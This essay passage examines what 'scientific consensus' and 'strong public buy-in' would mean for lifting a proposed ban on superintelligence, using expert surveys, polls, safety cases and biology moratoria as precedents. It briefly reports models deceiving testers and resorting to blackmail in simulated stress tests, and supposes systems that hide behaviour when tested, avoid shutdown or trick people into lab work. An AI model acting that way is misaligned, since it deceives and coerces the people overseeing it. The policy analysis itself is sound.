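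Sceptics doubt that the danger is well defined. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and formerly on safety at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could prove them wrong. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a deadly virus. He argues that a design is useless without the right temperature, sequence and surroundings, and that if making a virus were simple, drug design would be too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much smarter system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

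Khlaaf's standard also applies to claims of safety. A company that says its superintelligence will stay under control should be able to name a result that would prove that claim wrong. Xing's argument does not meet FLI's condition, because the difficulty of making one weapon is not evidence that people could control a superintelligence.

Richard Hanania concludes from the spread of risk estimates that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a fair description of the debate over how large the risk is, but there may be more agreement that nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence. Hubinger, Soares and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman all say so, despite working for very different organisations. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity, but they were judging AI as a whole rather than superintelligence.

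### Three thresholds applied to one survey

AI Impacts' figures can illustrate how much depends on the meaning of "broad". If the 1,489 respondents had been estimating the risk of lifting the ban, those whose estimates were below some limit could be counted as agreeing that lifting it is safe. A simple majority test would require more than half of the respondents to agree, and a stricter test would require 90%. A test of no serious dissent might allow at most 1% to disagree, which is 14 people.

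| Risk limit | Share who agree | Simple majority | 90% share | No serious dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 74% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Below 10% | 49% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| At most 1% | At least 25%, but under half | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Only the weakest test combined with the loosest limit produces a pass. That combination would let a government lift the ban while a quarter of the experts saw at least a one-in-four chance of catastrophe, which almost no signatory can have intended.

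The result at 10% depends on the law's wording. Many of the researchers probably answered exactly 10%, because people like round numbers. If the law required estimates of "at most 10%" instead of "below 10%", the same answers would probably produce a simple majority.

To pass the 90% test at a 10% limit, about 610 of the roughly 760 researchers who gave 10% or more would have to lower their estimates below 10%. That is a large shift, but opinion can change quickly, as it did when the median estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024. A single survey could reflect a temporary swing, so a careful legislator would want the result to hold over several years.

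### Can scientists get the evidence without building it?

Dean Ball objects that nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe without building much of it. This objection is a serious problem for the consensus condition. Scher and colleagues accept something close to his premise but conclude that governments should halt development until alignment is solved, which could take decades.

Researchers can learn something from weaker systems. Anthropic researchers have seen models deceive people in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated environments, without putting the public at risk. Researchers could also publish predictions before training each new model, such as how often it will try to mislead its testers, and then check the results. A long record of accurate predictions would be good evidence that they understood how behaviour changes with capability. Such a record would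 be weaker evidence about a system that could recognise a test and hide what it would do elsewhere.

Ball's objection shows that the condition would be hard to meet, but not that it is unreasonable. If the only conclusive experiment might kill everyone, the lack of other evidence is a poor reason to run it. But supporters who present the ban as temporary should be able to describe evidence that would satisfy them.

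### Employers and minorities

Many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers from the nonprofit Palisade Research that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. In the same interview series, Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risks. Employees who no longer believe this about their own work may already have left. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of recklessly racing to build systems they cannot fully control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

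Bias can also lead people to overestimate the risk. Safety nonprofits attract people who already fear AI, and some of their donors share that fear. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

Excluding AI company employees would remove a conflict of interest, but it would also exclude the people who have seen unreleased models. They could instead give evidence to a panel without voting. If company staff do vote, their ballots should be secret. Coxon said that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear privately. If he is right, their public statements are a poor guide to what they believe.

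Another problem with a strict test is that a few dissenters could keep the ban in place. In the example above, fifteen people out of 1,489 would be enough. Supporters can reply that when an error would be irreversible, a small group with a good argument should be able to stop everyone else. That reply is persuasive if the dissenters have found a specific flaw, but less so if they would reject any evidence.

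Giving a survey legal force would also give people a reason to manipulate it. An expert who wanted to keep the ban could report a risk of 90% whatever she believed, and a company could encourage hundreds of employees to publish at the venues the organisers sample from. Surveys are useful for showing what experts think, but a government should not let one decide whether to lift the ban.

### Safety cases and independent panels

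A safety case would let experts challenge particular steps in the developer's argument instead of relying on their general impression of the risk.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a good document no longer proves that anyone understands the system. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can now write safety arguments that look coherent but that no person has thought through. They propose four checks:

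- The argument must be logically sound.
- It must rest on evidence and fact.
- Its simplifications must be true enough for the decision at hand.
- It must agree with outside sources, or explain why it does not.

The official making the decision would also have to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise it when the evidence changes.

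The last of the four checks suggests a better role for consensus. The developer would have to answer each serious disagreement in the outside literature, so a minority would be heard without having an automatic veto. An independent panel could then decide whether the answers were good enough and publish its reasons and any dissents. The panel would also have a reason to refuse if its members could not understand how the system worked.

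The method is at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues have applied it to a fictional robotics company that used an AI to write its code, and to the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but they have not yet tested any real decision-makers. They say high-stakes decisions, such as those in aviation, need far more rigour and evidence than everyday ones. When uncertainty is greatest, the evidence may have to come from theory instead of direct measurement, as is likely with superintelligence.

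A safety case also covers one system in one setting, so it could not show that every developer would be careful. A panel could approve projects one at a time and inspect each company, but that would be a licensing regime, which Ball distinguished from a ban.

The members of such a panel might be chosen partly on their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, already runs a standing panel of AI experts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026, which anyone can later check. The institute also asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so it already uses a majority vote to settle a disputed term. Skill at forecasting software tests is better evidence of judgement than fame, though it may not carry over to judging superintelligence.

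Legislators would still have to choose the acceptable level of risk before the panel voted. Two members could agree completely about the science, and both estimate the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, but disagree about whether that was safe or reckless.

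## What would count as strong public buy-in?

Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence carried a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, they would have no special authority to say whether that risk was worth taking. The statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in", leaves part of that judgement to the public. FLI did not specify which public it meant or how to consult it. Scientists who wanted limits on genome editing in 2015 were no more precise when they asked for "broad societal consensus". Pollsters have since asked tens of thousands of people about advanced AI, but mostly about what they want now rather than what should be enough to lift a ban later.

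### Why ask the public?

"Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," Anthony Aguirre said in Hardin's press release. Companies do not normally ask, because people who dislike a new product can choose not to buy it. People could not opt out of superintelligence that way, because it could take away the job or political influence of someone who had never used it. Aguirre's complaint reflects what political theorists call the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Applied strictly, the principle would have required a worldwide vote on the smartphone. It is more persuasive for superintelligence because the signatories think the change could be irreversible, so voters could not correct a mistake at the next election.

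Medicine has a more developed standard for consent. A doctor has to explain the risks and alternatives, the patient must be free to refuse, and silence does not count as agreement. But a patient consents only for herself and can often change her mind, whereas a public that consented to superintelligence would bind the minority who refused, perhaps permanently. Both differences are reasons to ask for more than a bare majority, though they don't establish how much more a legislator should ask for.

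The weakest form of buy-in a government could accept is acquiescence, meaning that people use a technology and do not protest. John Locke argued in the 17th century that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government, and an AI company could argue that its hundreds of millions of users have consented in the same way. But use is poor evidence of consent, because people can find a chatbot useful and still wish that nobody had built it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society.

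### Polls, votes and citizens' assemblies

A poll can show that most people approve of developing superintelligence, but respondents answer in seconds and their answers have no legal force. A vote in a legislature does, but people elect representatives based on many issues, such as taxes and schools, so Parliament or Congress could legalise superintelligence against the wishes of most voters.

In principle, a referendum lets people vote on one issue separately from others. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected switching on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the plant never opened. But Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against a reactor they might otherwise have accepted. If the same narrow majority had voted yes, few people would have called it strong buy-in. The US would need another method,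 because its constitution does not provide for a national referendum.

A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people but gives them time to learn. Organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members question experts and discuss the evidence before they vote. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends in 2016 and 2017 on the country's abortion law and recommended liberalising it. In the 2018 referendum that followed, 66.4% voted to remove the constitutional ban. A government could use the same sequence for superintelligence, with an assembly making a recommendation before the whole electorate decides.

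Public deliberation can also work across borders. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University organised online deliberations among about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. They discussed how chatbots should behave, which is a much easier subject than whether to build superintelligence.

Superintelligence would affect the whole world, so it matters which countries' people get a say. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone affected. A single global vote would give more than a third of the ballots to people in India and China, and it is hard to imagine the US government accepting the result. It would also be a poor measure of opinion in countries where people cannot safely criticise their government. Requiring a majority in every country would let any one of them keep the ban in place. FLI's wording would allow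 any of these arrangements, or a vote only in the country where a company wants to build superintelligence.

### What FLI's own poll found

FLI released an American poll alongside the statement. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters first described "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. They gave examples, such as designing better AI systems, and told respondents that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents then chose how such AI should be developed:

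- 30% said it should never be developed.
- 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe.
- 16% took positions that the firm classed as ambiguous.
- 16% wanted it developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

The remaining 4% or so fell into none of these groups.

The widely quoted 64% is the sum of the first two groups. In the press release, Hardin gave it as the share who think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. But nearly half of those people said nobody should ever build it, and the rest chose "confirmation" without specifying that scientists must agree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which Aguirre co-wrote, also leaves out the people who said "never". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or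 Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives 64% for a second result too, the share who supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

The 5% is the share who wanted superhuman AI developed as quickly as possible. FLI presented it as support for the status quo, and Max Tegmark inferred from it that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim is defensible only if a race means going as fast as possible, because the 95% includes about one American in ten who was content with normal business processes, plus everyone who was ambiguous or undecided. The 64% figure is a better measure of how many clearly objected to the way companies were developing it.

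Bryson Gillette also asked about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled professionals and is closer to AGI. Fewer people objected to that, 56% or 57% depending on the page. In the firm's summary, just under 10% accept its development under current conditions, but in the detailed results 17% do.

Two-thirds of respondents thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and two-thirds thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to. About two-thirds also expected somebody to develop it. This expectation should not be treated as consent, since four times as many people expected superhuman AI as were content with how companies were developing it.

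FLI described its poll as the first large public survey that it knew of about systems of this kind, but there had been a smaller one. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that in a 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 63% wanted regulation to stop anyone from ever achieving superintelligent AI. Public reluctance therefore predates FLI's campaign for a prohibition by about two years.

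### How the alternatives change the answer

In FLI's poll, 73% of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% supported an immediate pause. At least 37% must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and regulation afterwards, or they may have just said yes to each policy that sounded cautious. A poll has to ask people to choose between the policies to find out which they prefer.

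The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). One option was a temporary ban on any system more powerful than today's, until research proves such systems safe. Some respondents had to choose between policies that included this ban and no regulation, or between the ban and mandatory safety standards.

Two polls from September 2026 show a similar effect. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters whether they supported Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's proposal for a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Public First, polling for Politico, instead asked 2,064 American adults to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, as The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports.

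| Choice put to Americans | For the ban or pause | Against it, or for the alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| The same ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
| Support or oppose the Sanders–Casar proposal | 68% | 25% | Common Dreams |
| Pause AI development or continue it | 48% | 31% | The Blaze |

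Support for an identical ban fell by 42 points when voters could choose standards instead. The AI Policy Institute concluded that voters were rejecting unregulated AI more than they were calling for prohibition. That is a fair reading, but the results do not show that voters would reject FLI's proposal, because the ban in the question would have stopped ordinary improvements to today's chatbots. When the institute asked about AI smarter than humans, 82% agreed that companies should not build it until they can demonstrate that they can control it.

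Support for a ban on superintelligence is probably lower than the 82% in the poll. Respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. A better test would have respondents choose between a ban on superintelligence alone and mandatory standards that permitted it.

The Data for Progress result has a different weakness, because the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban and respondents who wanted only one could not say so. Still, 63% of Republicans supported a proposal from two of the most left-wing members of Congress, which suggests that opposition to superintelligence depends less on party than views on most American political questions do.

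*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of the 1,000 registered voters Bryson Gillette surveyed in late September 2026 opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The firm had changed both the question and the kind of people it surveyed, so this result does not mean that opposition had fallen from the earlier 64%. The newer question mentioned only companies, so some of the 58% might accept a government project.

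Europeans and Canadians gave similar answers. Public First asked its question in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France as well as the US. In each country, 45–51% favoured a pause and 31–40% favoured continuing, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The six countries together have only about 8% of the world's people. In a British poll by Opinium, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards and 18% wanted to stop development altogether, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. So a majority wanted to halt development, but only about a third of that majority wanted to halt it for good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it completely.

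Answers to questions about danger depend just as much on wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. A few weeks later, the poll described by The Pulse of NH found that 33% saw a *high* risk of human extinction. Both figures may be right, because a person can be concerned about a risk she considers small.

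### Would proof of safety win people over?

FLI's poll gives a rough idea of what might happen if scientists did become convinced that superintelligence was safe. Suppose that everyone who wanted confirmation first then came round. Adding that 34% to the 16% who were already content would give

34% + 16% = 50%

and if all the people with ambiguous views joined them, support would reach 66%. The other 30% said "never". Even with the science settled, then, the result would lie somewhere between an even split and just under two-thirds. The second condition is therefore not redundant, because meeting the first would not automatically meet it.

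The real result could be lower. One respondent in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. This distrust was most common among people who opposed development, and they might not accept an announcement by scientists as confirmation. Some might also find other objections, such as unemployment, once safety was no longer the main one. But people who say "never" in a survey sometimes change their minds after years of good experience with a technology.

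The polls are good evidence that most Americans do not want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions, but they can't show how much support should be enough to lift a ban. A legislature would have to choose that number and the method of consultation, preferably before anyone knew which side would benefit. It could, for example, require a citizens' assembly to recommend lifting the ban and then 60% of voters to agree in two referendums held several years apart. These numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, like the two-thirds majorities in many constitutions, but everyone would know them in advance.

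### Do people know enough to decide?

Ignorance does not explain the opposition in FLI's poll, although most people know little about how AI works and critics can reasonably ask why their views should restrain researchers. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do. Among the 24% who scored highest, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest.

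However, the test favored people who had been reading about the dangers of AI, because it gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Other measures of knowledge show the opposite pattern. People who worked in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, although they also had the most to gain from it.

The two conditions for lifting the prohibition partly answer the critics, because scientists and the public would judge different things. Scientists would judge whether people could control superintelligence, while the public would judge whether it wanted the result, including the effects on work, dignity and the distribution of power. Expertise in computer science is little help with the second judgment. When asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents most often chose international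 scientific organisations and national regulators, so FLI's second condition may give the public more responsibility than many people want.

### Weak and changeable opinions

People can hold an opinion without caring much about it, and politicians can safely ignore a majority whose members will not change their votes over the issue. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, even though 70% wanted an agency to regulate it. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued in The Argument that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. By June 2026, 74% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, but some of them may have been predicting other people's concerns rather than reporting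 their own.

The low priority people give the issue is a better reason not to treat their silence as consent than a reason not to consult them. It also suggests that "strong" should refer to how strongly people hold their views as well as how many hold them. If 60% approved of superintelligence but few of them cared much, and 30% were passionately opposed, it would be odd to call that strong buy-in. Today the strong feeling is mostly on the opposing side. The Pulse of NH reports that 17% of Americans consider AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

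Opinion has also moved in both directions. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov finding that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. The Future of Life Institute puts the comparable figure for March 2025 at 37%. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favourable towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

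The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between March and the summer of 2026, while views on AI's effects and on regulation hardly changed. People can see a data centre from the road, which fits Jain and Yank-Jacobs's argument.

The September 2026 polls came during unusually alarming news. Public First began its survey the day after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In Britain, LBC found that almost one in four people had stopped using AI or cut back because of the warnings. These people were responding to real information, so their views should count, but nobody knows how long the effect will last.

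The risk that public opinion will change matters more when lifting a ban than when imposing one. Legislators can repeal a ban if alarm fades, but if they lift one during a few months of enthusiasm and a company builds a superintelligent system, they may not be able to undo the result. This is the best reason to require that support last for several years, including a period in which both sides have campaigned.

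### Could AI persuade people to agree?

AI systems could take part in that campaign. Bryson Gillette's 2026 definition of superintelligent AI, quoted by Mousicos, includes being better than people at persuasion. If such a system already existed, a public vote in its favour would be weak evidence of public buy-in. But that could happen only if the ban had already failed, because the vote comes before anyone may legally build the system.

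The practical concern is that AI weaker than superintelligence could sway public opinion. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory had a short conversation about it with a version of GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot persuaded them mainly with accurate evidence, so persuasion by AI is not always manipulation. AI could even help voters understand the arguments about superintelligence.

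The companies that want to build superintelligence also run the most popular chatbots. A law could forbid them to campaign through their products, much as some countries restrict political advertising on television, and auditors could test whether a chatbot's answers favoured its maker. Ordinary use would be harder to regulate. A voter who asked a chatbot whether to support lifting the ban would be taking advice from a product whose maker had billions of dollars at stake, and she might never think of it as advertising.

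## Have other moratoria waited for scientific consensus?

Biologists have halted lines of research several times because they feared what the work might lead to, and some set conditions for resuming that resemble FLI's. The closest cases concern recombinant DNA, heritable changes to the human genome, dangerous influenza viruses and mirror bacteria. The halt on recombinant DNA research and two halts on influenza research have ended, but none ended because scientists agreed that the work was safe.

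### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the combined DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, feared that genes from a tumour virus might infect laboratory workers through the bacterium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Paul Berg of Stanford University then postponed his experiments because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

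In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The deferral was to last until the hazards "have been better evaluated" or until "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread".

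Let E stand for a better evaluation of the hazards and M for adequate methods of containing them. The halt would last until

E ∨ M

or in words, until either one was achieved. FLI's statement requires both of its conditions. The 1974 condition was also easier to meet because "better evaluated" does not require the hazards to turn out small.

Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had pioneered the technique, signed the letter. The equivalent today would be the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signing FLI's statement. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the moratorium. That is hard to prove because nobody inspected the laboratories. But it is plausible, because few laboratories could do the work and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, paid for most of it.

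In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the halt. They still disagreed about the risks. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that few if any participants thought the methods free of risk, and said their own ignorance was the reason for caution. Most participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as copying genes for toxins.

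The scientists who resumed recombinant DNA research were relying on the second half of the 1974 condition, that there be adequate methods to prevent the molecules from spreading. They were partly relying on future safeguards, because the weakened bacteria meant to make the work safer were still in development. In July 1976 the NIH issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The NIH relaxed its rules within a few years, after experience had shown that the dangers were minimal. Scientists therefore reached something like a consensus on safety after they resumed the work, largely by doing it.

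The scientists at Asilomar set no condition about public consent, but Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, did. In July 1976 its council stopped the riskier experiments in the city. A board of residents heard evidence for months and recommended allowing them under somewhat stricter rules than the NIH's. The council made those rules law in February 1977. The National Library of Medicine overlooks this law when it says that none of the federal, state and local controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

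### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations inherit. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, made such editing much easier in the 2010s. An international summit discussed the subject in December 2015. Its organising committee concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create children "unless and until" the safety and efficacy issues "have been resolved" and "there is broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

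As with FLI's conditions, both of these are necessary, and the committee did not promise to approve anything once they were met. But the committee wanted broad agreement in *society* and did not specify how many scientists had to consider the safety issues resolved. It would also have judged each medical use separately, whereas FLI treats superintelligence as a single project. Society might, for example, accept preventing Huntington's disease but reject choosing a child's height. The committee also wanted the question revisited regularly, which FLI's sentence does not require.

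A summit committee cannot forbid anything, so compliance depended on national laws, many of them older than the summit. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, who served on the committee, cites a 2014 survey of 39 countries in *Human Genome Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The survey found that 25 had a legal ban and four more had one in official guidelines. The US blocks clinical trials indirectly, through a spending law that stops regulators from reviewing applications for them.

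The requirement for societal consensus began to weaken within 14 months. In February 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials "should be permitted" for compelling medical reasons under strict oversight. Baylis (2017), in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus*, objected that the committee had changed the question for the public from whether to edit embryos at all to whether to go beyond treating disease. The Hastings Center's *Engineering Consensus in the Development of Genome Editing Policy* claims that the committee's report "effectively lifted" the 2015 moratorium, but this is an exaggeration because American law still prevented any trial.

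*Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* credits the German Ethics Council with noticing a subtle change in expert opinion. Experts had moved from saying that heritable editing was impermissible while its risks were unknown to saying that it would be permissible once they were known, which turned a necessary condition into a sufficient one. The same could happen to FLI's demand, particularly the version that would prohibit superintelligence "until" its conditions are met.

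In November 2018, while a second summit was under way in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned him for lacking an adequate medical reason, designing the study badly, protecting his subjects poorly and working in secret. It also proposed a "translational pathway" towards clinical trials, but left out societal consensus. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He has since returned to gene-editing research without government support.

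#### The calls of 2019 and 2025

In March 2019, scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a formal global moratorium on editing human embryos, except in laboratory research. Axios' *NIH and experts call for global moratorium on editing human embryos* (2019) reported that they wanted it to last five years while governments agreed on a framework for later decisions. The NIH supported the proposal, which would have expired in 2024, but governments did not jointly adopt it.

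Much of the argument over FLI's statement had already been made about this proposal. The law professor Alta Charo, who had helped write the 2017 report, thought a global consensus was "simply impossible" and asked whether it would be measured by majority, polling or voting. Baylis answered that consensus meant neither unanimity nor majority rule, and that the process of seeking it mattered most. Her earlier article cites a Navajo practice of discussing a question until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their case worth pressing. That might work for a community whose members expect to go on living together, but it is harder to imagine among governments and companies that stand to gain billions from holding out.

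Jennifer Doudna, who co-invented CRISPR editing, worried about a moratorium "of indefinite length". Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire called this a straw man in the Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, since the proposal had a fixed term. Their reply would not apply to FLI's proposal, which set no term. In the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019), the academies' presidents restored a condition that the Hong Kong organisers had dropped, recognising a need for broad societal consensus "before making any decisions". In March 2023, a third summit still found heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", according to WNYC's *Ethical concerns temper optimism about gene-editing for human diseases*.

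Three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy asked for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing in May 2025. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), Bruce Levine of the University of Pennsylvania said scientists lacked the tools to make the technique safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". The signatories wanted stronger laws and wanted institutions to deny money, academic credit and equipment to anyone who went ahead. They also had a commercial interest in the moratorium, because their members sell treatments that edit a patient's own cells and a scandal over edited babies could damage that business.

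The moratorium has conditions as well as a time limit. In November 2025, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* said heritable editing should remain off-limits until the world had robust governance, a compelling medical justification and evidence of safety over several generations, starting with other primates. Macaques take roughly four years to mature, so following three generations would take about twelve years, and meeting the organisations' safety condition could take longer than their moratorium lasts.

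Private money is now putting pressure on the prohibition against starting pregnancies with edited embryos. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes several American start-ups that have considered doing this. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from one of them, Origin Genomics, which is testing its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, wants to persuade the public that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) repeated the case for waiting at least ten years.

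#### A ban that Britain did lift

Britain has lifted a ban on a related technique. Mitochondrial donation replaces the small part of an embryo's genetic material that lies outside the cell nucleus, to prevent an inherited disease. British law prohibited implanting such embryos, but from 2008 it let Parliament permit this by regulation. The fertility regulator commissioned several scientific reviews and a public consultation, and in 2015 MPs voted by 382 to 128 to allow the technique. The regulator approved cautious clinical use in December 2016, after a further review.

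Britain's decision to allow mitochondrial donation is the best precedent for lifting a ban after consulting both scientists and the public. But the 2014 scientific panel found only that there was no evidence the techniques were unsafe, a much lower standard than broad agreement that they will be safe. Parliament could also permit a few closely supervised treatments at one clinic, where a failure would have harmed a small number of families.

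### Influenza

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They wanted time to explain its benefits and let governments discuss the risks, and they set no scientific test for resuming. The pause lasted until January 2013, when a group of 40 researchers declared that it had achieved its aims in some countries and that work could resume wherever governments had settled their safety rules. The researchers who had agreed to stop decided when to start again, though critics still thought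 some of the experiments should never happen.

The American government imposed its own halt in October 2014, after federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. It withheld new funding from projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible between mammals through the air. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which the NIH later exempted. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and a federal advisory board and an outside contractor spent much of the next two years assessing the risks and benefits of the research.

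The NIH resumed funding gain-of-function experiments in December 2017 under a policy that required a government panel to review the riskiest proposals first. The government had met its condition for ending the pause, but scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a stricter policy.

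### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such a bacterium, which could then spread widely and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

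The scientists argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that these would not pose extraordinary dangers, and that funders should refuse to support attempts. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one, as FLI's statement does for superintelligence. But the scientists asked for evidence rather than a consensus, and did not say who would judge it. The group included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, and Kate Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the project up.

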